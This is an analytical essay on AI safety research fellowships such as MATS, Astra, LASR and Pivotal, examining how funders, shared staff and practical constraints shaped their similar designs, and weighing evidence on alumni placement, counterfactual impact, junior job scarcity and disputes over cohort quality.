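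Open Philanthropy has also paid for research training in other formats. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* records $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and compute for interns at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. These interns work at one research center and do not choose from mentors across the field, so Open Philanthropy did not require every training program it funded to follow the MATS design.

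Funders can still influence a design without requiring it. Anyone who reads that a funder is proud of supporting MATS has a reason to propose something similar. According to the governance call, first grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and other funders should ideally support smaller projects. A program with paid staff, stipends and an office can easily spend that much, but a volunteer-run camp may not need to. But the grant to AI Safety Hub was well below that range, so Open Philanthropy didn't always apply this preference.

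Funders can also choose who starts programs. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes creating new funding opportunities by headhunting founders. A funder that recruits a founder may influence the program's design before anyone applies for a grant. Most of the programs probably didn't start this way, since MATS, ERA, LASR and SPAR all grew out of student groups or university initiatives, but recruitment by funders could matter more for future programs.

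Having more than one funder didn't guarantee independent judgments. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, the same year she started working at Open Philanthropy. An applicant who failed to persuade her at one might also have failed at the other.

Her more recent advice doesn't favor copying MATS, though. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) encourages founders to form their own views about what would work and not to "anchor too strongly to past work". Its list of projects that would be good to start now includes media, student retreats, workshops for policymakers and programs for mid-career professionals, but not another mentored research fellowship for beginners. She also recommends jobs at Constellation and Kairos, so she still wants to strengthen the existing programs. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its biggest grantees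 include MATS, Constellation and LISA.

Ryan Kidd of MATS has a nearly opposite complaint about funders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he claimed that grantmakers had held back the growth of new organizations, sometimes deliberately. He accepted that this could be right in specific cases but thought it discouraged ambitious projects. Kidd didn't name the grantmakers or organizations he had in mind. He also acknowledged his conflict of interest as a founder and said the essay had less evidence behind it than he would like.

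If Kidd is right, funders may have increased the number of programs by keeping each one small. He reported that mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers it sent into the field grew only 1.25-fold. Other programs could recruit some of the people MATS had no room for. That would explain why there are so many fellowships, but not why they are alike.

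The funders seem to have determined which programs could grow and what they could pay. None of these calls or grants required the MATS design, so there is little evidence of coercion in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. Funders may still have preferred familiar proposals, but judging how strong that preference was would require the rejected applications.

### Whether the founders copied MATS

In 2022, someone on an AI safety forum wanted a bigger version of MATS and more programs to compete with it. A reader replied that they had already suggested a competitor at MIT to a MATS organizer at a conference in San Francisco. According to the reader, the organizer said that only one of the two programs could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring.

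The writer agreed that mentors were scarce but thought new programs could work despite the shortage. Training like Refine's, which helped people develop their own research agendas, needs fewer mentors. Moderately experienced researchers could supervise beginners, much as graduate students supervise undergraduates. A new program could also recruit different people, as PIBBSS did. The writer therefore wanted competitors to experiment with the design, so an exact copy of MATS would have met only part of the request.

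The estimate of 15 mentors soon looked too low. MATS alone listed 17 for its program that winter. PIBBSS had found 14 for its first summer, and the Berkeley students who started SPAR recruited 12 supervisors the following spring, most of whom listed no MATS affiliation. Some were junior, and the MATS organizer may have meant only researchers who could supervise someone full-time. But the writer's point was that a program had many more people to ask if it accepted less experienced mentors or shared them among a team.

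None of the founders' accounts names MATS as the model for a new program. The SPAR organizers credited a program at Stanford AI Alignment and the Oxford student group, so at least some founders were willing to admit copying. LASR and Pivotal mentioned MATS, but as another program in the same field. ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS began too early to have taken their basic form from the full-time MATS program.

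MATS's success wasn't obvious at the start, which is another reason to doubt that the early programs copied it. Organizers who copy whatever seems to work would have had less reason to copy MATS in 2022 than in 2025. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and has mentored for MATS, told Bergal that MATS and Redwood had represented two different philosophies for increasing the amount of safety research. He was unsure which was better, but thought MATS looked at least competitive. He added that a rule of thumb that would have led people not to work on MATS in its early days had turned out badly.

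Imitation fits the dates when the programs adopted particular features. Pivotal introduced applications to individual mentors and offered extensions in 2025, after it had shared an office with MATS scholars. Astra had an extension by 2026, after Kidd had publicly listed MATS's extension among its advantages. Neither program has said that it borrowed these ideas, but imitation is a good explanation for changes that established programs made after watching MATS.

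MATS and Astra both paid a stipend of $30 an hour in the winter of 2023–24. A simpler explanation for this match is that AI Safety Support handled the stipends for both programs. It paid the MATS scholars, and Open Philanthropy gave it $617,000 for the Astra fellows. Its staff could have suggested the same rate, or Constellation could have asked them what MATS paid. Using one rate would have saved work and kept the programs from competing on pay.

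Imitation of MATS therefore probably led to some later additions, especially at Pivotal, but it is a poor explanation for the basic idea of a mentored fellowship.

### People and offices in common

MATS changed through its own participants. According to Bergal, full-time students at Stanford started the program. Kidd was doing a physics PhD in Australia when he joined the first round, after FHI and another organization had turned him down. While doing research with John Wentworth, he sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve MATS. The organizers invited him to join them, and he has led the program with Christian Smith since late 2022.

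In the winter of 2021–22, Kidd also attended Icecone, a workshop on AI risk run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped organize Redwood's first bootcamp. He met Shlegeris there, as well as Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Kidd has said that without the workshop he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow. He therefore knew people at the funder before MATS became a full-time program.

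Cotra has ties to several of the other organizations. She advised Astra fellows in early 2024, as did her colleagues Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, according to *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*. She also offered a job to Max Nadeau, who had been a teaching assistant at one of Redwood's bootcamps and then an intern there. Staff at a funder could therefore judge the fellowships from their own experience as advisers, and former participants could later decide on grants.

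The table gives some of the clearest examples of people who moved between programs or worked with several.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | MATS participant | Co-leads MATS and co-founded LISA |
| Evan Hubinger | First MATS mentor | Astra adviser |
| Ethan Perez | MATS mentor | Adviser at Astra, listed mentor at Anthropic |
| Marius Hobbhahn | MATS scholar under Hubinger | Founded Apollo, a source of LASR supervisors |
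| Martín Soto | PIBBSS fellow | Astra fellow, then UK AI Security Institute |
| Tilman Räuker | ERA research manager | Director of Pivotal |
| Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney | CERI fellows | ERA research managers |
| Catherine Brewer | CERI fellow, then GovAI fellow | AI governance staff at Open Philanthropy |
| Max Nadeau | Teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp | Technical AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy |

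Constellation quotes Soto in its advertising for Astra, and Bergal chose Brewer, Nadeau, Kidd and Hobbhahn to illustrate successful careers. These examples show that the connections exist, but not how common such careers are.

Many organizers also had similar training before they entered AI safety. Kidd had helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. In the discussion under his essay, he cited himself, a founder who had worked with the Cambridge group and another from the Centre for Effective Altruism as people whose field-building experience had helped their organizations succeed. Such groups often run reading courses, retreats and one-to-one conversations for newcomers. Organizers who had learned to bring people into a field this way would probably think of a cohort with social events and personal guidance, even if they had never studied MATS.

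The offices gave these people frequent chances to compare programs. When Open Philanthropy funded Constellation's office in June 2023, about 20 organizations and some Open Philanthropy staff used it. Kidd described Constellation and LISA as places grantmakers often visit. In London, LISA has housed MATS scholars, LASR teams, and Pivotal and PIBBSS fellows, and it now has places for Astra fellows based in Britain. An organizer there could ask someone at lunch how another program handled extensions, and the conversation would leave no written record.

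The timing of changes is better evidence than the overlap itself. Pivotal got research managers at about the time Räuker arrived from the same job at ERA, which is the clearest example of a person bringing a feature from one program to another. Astra is a weaker case because, although it opened with four advisers who also mentored for MATS, it added research managers and an extension later. Those could have come from staff, from the office or from watching MATS at a distance.

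Shared people and places are the best-supported explanation for why the programs have similar details. They also make it hard to separate normative isomorphism from imitation, because when someone moves to a new program and sets up what worked at the last one, both are happening.

### What the constraints can explain

A shortage of experienced researchers would push any organizer toward some of the same choices. Mentors with only an hour or two a week have to leave the rest of the work to fellows and staff. This is probably why both ERA and MATS created research managers in 2023, apparently without copying each other. Limited mentor time also favors short programs, since busy researchers can commit to a few months more easily than to a few years.

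But organizers dealt with the shortage in several ways. LASR and SPAR put beginners into teams, and SPAR accepted more junior mentors. PIBBSS chose fellows who needed less supervision, Redwood Research supplied its own staff, and AI Safety Camp did without mentors. The shortage explains why organizers had to use mentors sparingly, but not why so many settled on individual mentoring with support from research managers.

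The shortage of willing mentors has also eased. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for its summer 2022 program, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Some of the rejected mentors were probably not good enough, since MATS relies on a committee of experts to choose them. Even so, MATS has far more mentors to choose from than when the worldwide supply was 15. If scarcity alone had produced the design, MATS should by now have less need for it. MATS still has reasons to keep it, because each mentor's weekly hours are limited and the staff, mentors and funders are used to it.

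University holidays plausibly explain the ten-week summer programs that SERI and CERI ran for students, but they explain the winter programs much less well. MATS, LASR, GovAI and Pivotal have all scheduled programs of nine to 13 weeks between January and April, when most universities are teaching and students would have to take time off to attend. If holidays still determined the length, the winter programs would be much shorter than the summer ones. The organizers probably kept a length first chosen to suit students and found that it also suited mentors, offices and a schedule of two or three cohorts a year.

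Visa rules limited how long some programs could run but didn't determine their length. They plausibly influenced the American programs, since 12 weeks just fits the three months that MATS scholars from abroad could usually stay. But the British programs LASR, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal also run for nine to 13 weeks, although Britain allowed longer stays. Astra and the OpenAI fellowship accept people on J-1 visas and last five months, while MATS sponsors the same visa and has stayed at ten or 12 weeks.

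GovAI is the best available test of whether shared constraints explain the likeness. Its fellowship existed by 2019, and it now has a cohort, a supervisor for each fellow, a stipend and a length of 12 weeks. The idea of paying newcomers to do a few months of supervised research didn't depend on MATS's example. But GovAI doesn't advertise research managers or a separate extension, and its fellows choose their own topics before staff find them a supervisor. It recruits for the same season as the other London programs and also depends on experienced researchers with little spare time, so if those pressures made the optional features necessary, GovAI should have adopted them too.

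Shared constraints therefore explain the basic form well, but they poorly explain the additions that MATS, Pivotal and Astra have in common. GovAI's example doesn't rule out a common ancestor, since GovAI was once part of FHI. It doesn't completely rule out the funders' influence either, because Open Philanthropy's governance call uses GovAI's fellowships as an example. The much older university summer research programs for undergraduates are better evidence for shared constraints, because they are less connected to this small group of people and donors.

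## What the programs achieved, and the case against more of them

MATS, LASR and Astra all say that at least 80% of their former participants went into AI safety. MATS explained its method most fully in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which covers its first four rounds. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles and found a similar share across nine fellowships. But these figures are based on different groups of people, counted in different ways.

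| Source | Figure | People covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% do alignment research | 72 alumni from 2021 to 2023 | Survey |
| MATS, 2026 | 80% work directly in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Not given with the figure |
| LASR | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Earlier cohorts | Not given with the figure |
| Astra | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort, about 20 people | Not given with the figure |
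| Clay | About 80% work in AI safety | 647 profiles | AI tools and his own judgment |

About 56 (78%) of the 72 alumni who answered the MATS survey were doing alignment research. Those 72 were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

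It also includes the 29% who were doing independent research, which could mean a year on a grant or a few unpaid months between jobs. One alumnus had applied for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

In its 2026 call for applications, MATS limited the 80% figure to people who finished before 2025. This is reasonable because more recent fellows may still be in the extension, but it leaves out the largest cohorts. In 2024, MATS was also looking up where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% figure comes from that search, it doesn't depend on who answers surveys.

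LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work" in the field, which would include someone who left after six months. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort work in AI safety now, but when it advertised the program on a forum, it said that 80% had "landed" full-time jobs. The cohort had about 20 fellows, so one person changing careers moves the figure by five percentage points.

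### What participants would have done anyway

None of these figures measures a program's counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the program. A fellowship that admitted only people certain to enter the field could report a perfect record without helping anyone. This is a serious problem for programs that accept a few percent of applicants and prefer those who have already done research.

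Many participants had other ways into the field. When MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer, 50% chose independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company. Kidd described the usual alternative as applying for funding, moving to a city with many AI safety researchers and hoping that a mentor answers an email. This is probably slower and lonelier than MATS, but some people who do it will end up in the same jobs as MATS participants.

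In the 2024 survey, MATS also asked alumni to judge the program's effect, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure is hard to use because "possibly" is so vague. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Alumni had to guess what would have happened without MATS, and those who liked the program may have given it too much credit. A few alumni mentioned drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another left feeling they had no place in AI safety.

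The effect on the field can also be negative. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a person who had recruited for MIRI's AIRCS workshops between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious success was a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety and then decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit their job and went to OpenAI to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

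Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies, while 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. Across all nine fellowships, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at a leading AI company outside an explicit safety team. MATS argued in 2023 that adding one typical scholar working on safety was worth adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve. This ratio is a guess, but at rates of 2% or 4.5% the conclusion would hold even if the ratio were much less favorable.

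The organizers of an introductory course on AI alignment made one of the few attempts to estimate how many participants would have entered AI safety anyway. Two years after their 2022 course, 123 participants were working roughly full-time in the field, including 18 who had already been doing so before it began. Using surveys and participants' original career plans, the organizers estimated that another 85 would have entered without the course, though perhaps later. By that estimate, the course brought in the remaining 20, about one in six of the 123. A fellowship may have a larger effect because it gives each person far more time and money, but the share of fellows it brings into the field could still be well below an 80% placement rate.

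Researchers who study other fellowships compare the winners with unsuccessful applicants. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* examines a Dutch grant that funds young researchers to spend up to two years abroad. A committee ranks the proposals, and the study compares applicants who just got the grant with those who just missed it. These two groups should be about equally promising, so if their careers later differ, the grant is a likely reason. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) likewise uses records on people who applied for an American biomedical fellowship between 1996 and 2008.

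MATS could do something similar with its waitlist. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 others. These numbers come from MATS (2026), an unsigned and apparently AI-assisted analysis of internal data that MATS may not have meant to make public. Some waitlisted people will have joined another program, so the comparison would partly show how much better MATS is than the next-best fellowship. That would help a funder decide whether to enlarge MATS, but not whether the field needs ten such programs.

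MATS acknowledges the gap in its evidence. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, it called its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will have to estimate what one more fellow or mentor is worth, counting only what would not have happened otherwise.

Even a good comparison might miss the most important results. In the comments on MATS's summer 2023 review, someone apparently on its staff found it plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. If so, that may matter more than whether 75% or 85% of the cohort found jobs. But nobody could reliably detect such an effect by comparing 120 fellows with 63 people on a waitlist, because founders like Apollo's are too rare.

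### Alumni whom several programs count

Jazon Szabo had already completed LASR and MATS when he joined ERA in the summer of 2026. If he takes a job in AI safety, all three programs can accurately count him as a success, so adding their totals together would count him three times.

Clay's data show how common this is. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
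|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay found 13 people who had done both MATS and SPAR, and 13 who had done both GovAI and ERA. The real overlap is probably larger, because people who have completed a selective fellowship may leave less selective ones off their profiles.

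He thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another program at about the same level. A reader disagreed, pointing out that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. Both could be right, depending on the fellow. A second program helps someone who uses it to finish a difficult project, but someone who joins because no employer has made an offer may just be waiting at a funder's expense.

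### Jobs for the graduates

There may not be enough junior positions for everyone the programs train. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open positions at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Anthropic's public job board had a similar share of junior positions. The one-day count misses jobs at other organizations and jobs that employers fill through people they know. Even so, four is far fewer than the 120 places MATS offered that summer.

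Fellows may have an advantage over other applicants, which would explain how 80% of them find work in the field when junior jobs are this scarce. In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person directly, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. A fellowship provides that evidence. But if an organization has one opening and gives it to a MATS fellow instead of an equally good stranger, MATS has changed who got the job without adding a researcher to the field, even though the hire would count as a success in a survey of alumni.

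In 2023, MATS had answered the complaint about jobs. It expected more employers and funders to enter the field, and it thought alumni who returned to universities or industry could still use their skills on AI safety later. Its strongest point was that some alumni create jobs for others. It could then name three teams or organizations that alumni had started. *Applying to MATS* now gives the number as more than 30 and says about 10% of alumni have co-founded one. Organizations like Apollo probably employ people who never attended MATS, so alumni who start them add jobs to the field instead of only filling existing ones.

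### What employers lack

The people Teichman interviewed thought the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even organizations with money to spend prefer to hire people who need little help. Some large organizations had room to grow but couldn't get permission for more positions.

The estimate that only about 15 people could mentor for MATS was soon out of date, and mentor applications are now growing faster than fellow applications. But someone who can guide a fellow for an hour a week may not be able to manage four employees for years. The fellowships have found enough mentors for twelve weeks of research, and their graduates then face a shortage of managers when they look for jobs.

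Kidd's figures support this. The number of researchers MATS sends into the field grows by only 25% a year, more slowly than either group of applicants. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at that rate it would become only about six times larger. Reaching even the low end of his range would require growth of 33% a year, and reaching the high end would require 78%.

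Employers also named skills that candidates lacked. In technical research, the hardest to find was research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and drop a bad one without constant guidance. AI companies wanted people who could navigate large existing codebases, which few fellows get to practice. In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Employers thought people learned this mainly by working in government.

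Their suggestions for the programs partly conflict. Some wanted more time to observe candidates, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research. They also wanted each fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from the mentor, which would be easy to add and more informative than another paper with several authors.

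MATS conducted the interviews and wrote them up, and it also provides what many of these employers said they needed. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews in governance than in technical research. A reader asked how accurate the predictions in a similar 2024 report had been, and MATS hadn't checked. The findings are still useful because several are inconvenient for MATS, such as the view that its program is too short to judge whether participants can work independently.

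### A pipeline for researchers

Some of the employers wanted more "Amplifiers", MATS's term for people who can run projects, manage teams or explain research to a government. MATS calls people who carry out experiments on an existing research agenda "Iterators", and those who invent new agendas "Connectors". Employers mostly want Iterators now, but many expect AI systems to take over much of that work. They already find that senior engineers use AI tools much better than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing.

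One critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. According to the critic, someone who narrowly misses a research place might be outstanding in government or advocacy, but never tries because every path they can see involves research. Employers then fill management jobs with former fellows, whose commitment to AI safety is easier to recognize.

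An experienced hiring manager replied that this preference can make sense. They would choose a researcher with no management training over a manager with no technical background, because the researcher could learn to manage people on the job, while it is much harder to teach a manager enough about the research to set priorities. The critic said this had changed their mind. But the reply is about managing researchers, and doesn't show that a research fellowship is the best training for someone who will run an office, organize a conference or draft legislation.

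### Whether MATS participants got better or worse

In 2025, Kidd wrote in a comment on his essay that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was astonished, because he thought the typical participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of the program, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival, and they lost interest when he talked about strategy. He accepted that they might be better at machine learning.

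Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025, and that mentors' ratings, CodeSignal programming test scores and job placements had all improved. He thought Habryka was wrong about half the participants and was really noticing a shift from theoretical research toward experiments.

A lower acceptance rate doesn't show that a cohort is as strong as earlier ones. If a program takes 30 of 90 applicants one year and 100 of 2,300 a few years later, its acceptance rate falls from 33% to 4.3%. But if only 50 of the later applicants are as good as the original 30, at least half of the new cohort will be weaker. A popular program also attracts people who apply to everything, and a shorter application form attracts more of them.

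Habryka went further and argued that his own explanation predicted a falling rate. In his view, as MATS becomes more prestigious, more people learn how to look like good candidates, and its measures of quality become less reliable. Kidd said the rate wasn't meant to be proof by itself.

The mentors' ratings are better evidence, since mentors have watched the fellows work. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the average rating for four cohorts. It comes from the same unsigned set of analyses as the waitlist figures.

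| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sixth | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Seventh | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Eighth | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Ninth | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

If these figures are right, ratings showed no steady trend. The eighth cohort, from summer 2025, was the latest to have finished when Kidd and Habryka argued, and its average rating was slightly lower than the sixth's. The analysis also suggests that CodeSignal scores helped predict who got into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Higher scores are therefore weak evidence of better researchers, though the lack of a relation may be partly because most of the people admitted had high scores, which left few differences to compare.

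Habryka suspected that ratings would rise anyway as MATS recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill. Kidd agreed that this was essentially what had happened and thought it was a good thing. The two disagreed about whether a fellow who runs excellent experiments but seldom thinks about strategy is a success. The employers Teichman interviewed partly supported both views. They mostly want people who can run experiments quickly, but they also recommended that fellows learn which dangers are plausible and which research would address them. MATS has tried to teach this through discussions, but scholars often skipped them.

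A fellow who attended the fourth and eighth programs gave an account somewhere between the two, saying that quality had probably dropped slightly. The earlier cohort had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. In the later cohort, most were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. The fellow proposed testing applicants, without internet access, on basic alignment questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Repeating the test at the end of the program would show whether Habryka's claim about half the participants was right.

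Another reader's explanation for the change was that the first rounds could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had a program to join. Once they had attended, later and larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. This could happen even if MATS became better at choosing among applicants.

In the same argument, one critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment in favor of easy research that sounded useful. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, that a committee of experts had advised on the decision, and that he had offered both mentors help with hiring. The critic later called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had come across, but still thought Kidd shouldn't leave such judgments to a committee.

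### Pressure for quick results

Richard Ngo, who has mentored for MATS, had a different worry after a recent MATS poster session, where he thought most projects were fairly shallow and few were even heading toward a deep understanding of how intelligence works. He contrasted this with his 2017 internship under Owain Evans, when he mostly sat and thought about AI safety for three months. He produced some blog posts and nothing that would have impressed an employer, but he believes the internship helped him think more deeply later.

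Ngo attributed this to incentives, because even if a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, a project that other people can easily recognize does more for the fellows' careers. For his latest cohort, he therefore chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking without feeling they had to produce something. An applicant with no technical background replied that mentors willing to supervise that kind of work had been incredibly difficult to find, and that most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

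The extension should reduce the pressure, since fellows who expect to stay can start slower projects. When a reader suggested that competition for extension funding kept fellows from discussing strategy, Kidd replied that 75% of the last cohort had continued. Fellows may also overestimate how much a quick paper helps them. Employers told Teichman that they learned more from working with someone, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, than from a publication. But a mentor's recommendation only helps with people who know the mentor, so a paper can still help with everyone else.

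Ngo's own approach may be the best answer, because MATS lets mentors choose fellows for different qualities. A program like LASR, which promises every team a paper, is less able to do this. PIBBSS is closer to what Ngo wants, as another reader pointed out, but the disappointing write-ups from its first round show the risk of this approach.

### Larger programs or different ones

An organizer of Pivotal's first fellowship has argued that even very ambitious growth at MATS and Astra would not produce enough researchers. Some capable people won't move to Berkeley or London, or can't risk their income. Others don't apply because the programs don't seem meant for people like them. The organizer suggested programs for specific groups, such as historians, debaters, consultants and financial traders, and shared offices where SPAR participants outside the main cities could work together. New programs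 might also attract people more willing to take risks, as the organizer had seen in Pivotal's first fellowship and in the first cohort of ARENA, a technical training program.

The organizer admitted that nobody knows how many good people the existing programs miss, and that a program's reputation may matter more to applicants than whether it is designed for them. One reader agreed that variety was valuable but didn't think the argument showed that starting new programs should take priority over expanding existing ones. Another objection in the comments was that the real limit is the number of paid positions, so people who finish a program without finding one will probably lose their new skills or leave the field.

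The evidence about first cohorts is also weak. If early MATS participants were unusually committed because they had waited years for such a program, a new program today can't count on finding a similar group. It might find one by recruiting people no program has sought before, which is a reason to choose a new audience rather than repeat the MATS design with different mentors.

Expanding an established program like MATS has practical advantages, since it already has staff, housing and a name that employers recognize. MATS also turns away most would-be mentors, some of whom might be good enough. In the unsigned analysis, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in how mentors rated fellows, depending on the cohort. If selection is that uncertain, some rejected applicants are probably as good as those accepted, and MATS could admit more fellows without lowering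 their average quality much.

Growth has drawbacks, though. A reader of Kidd's essay argued that newcomers need strong peers and time to learn what is already known in a field, and that sorting through more applicants takes up skilled people's time. Habryka feared that people who think they deserve a place would work to distort the field's judgment. Kidd hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and thought selective programs like MATS could keep their standards even if introductory courses admitted almost anyone.

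MATS is trying to grow and diversify at once. Besides adding a third yearly cohort, it now has a founding and field-building track for generalists who want to start something new. Constellation planned to start a residency for generalists, the Generator Residency, in the summer of 2026. Both programs address the complaint that the pipeline produces only researchers, and successful founders also create jobs.

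Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, doubts that junior people should start organizations, because a founder has to keep making hard judgments without a mentor and often gets no clear sign when one is wrong. He generally recommends some experience in the field first, even for field-building. Kidd agreed that research organizations need strong researchers in charge but thought other kinds could suit people who learn as they go. He also said he had done little to encourage the alumni who became founders, apart from giving a short talk in each program and inviting people to speak to him. He expected that most of them had already been interested. The new track's effect will be hard to measure, as with the fellowships, because some participants would have founded an organization without it. Its first cohort finishes on December 4, 2026.
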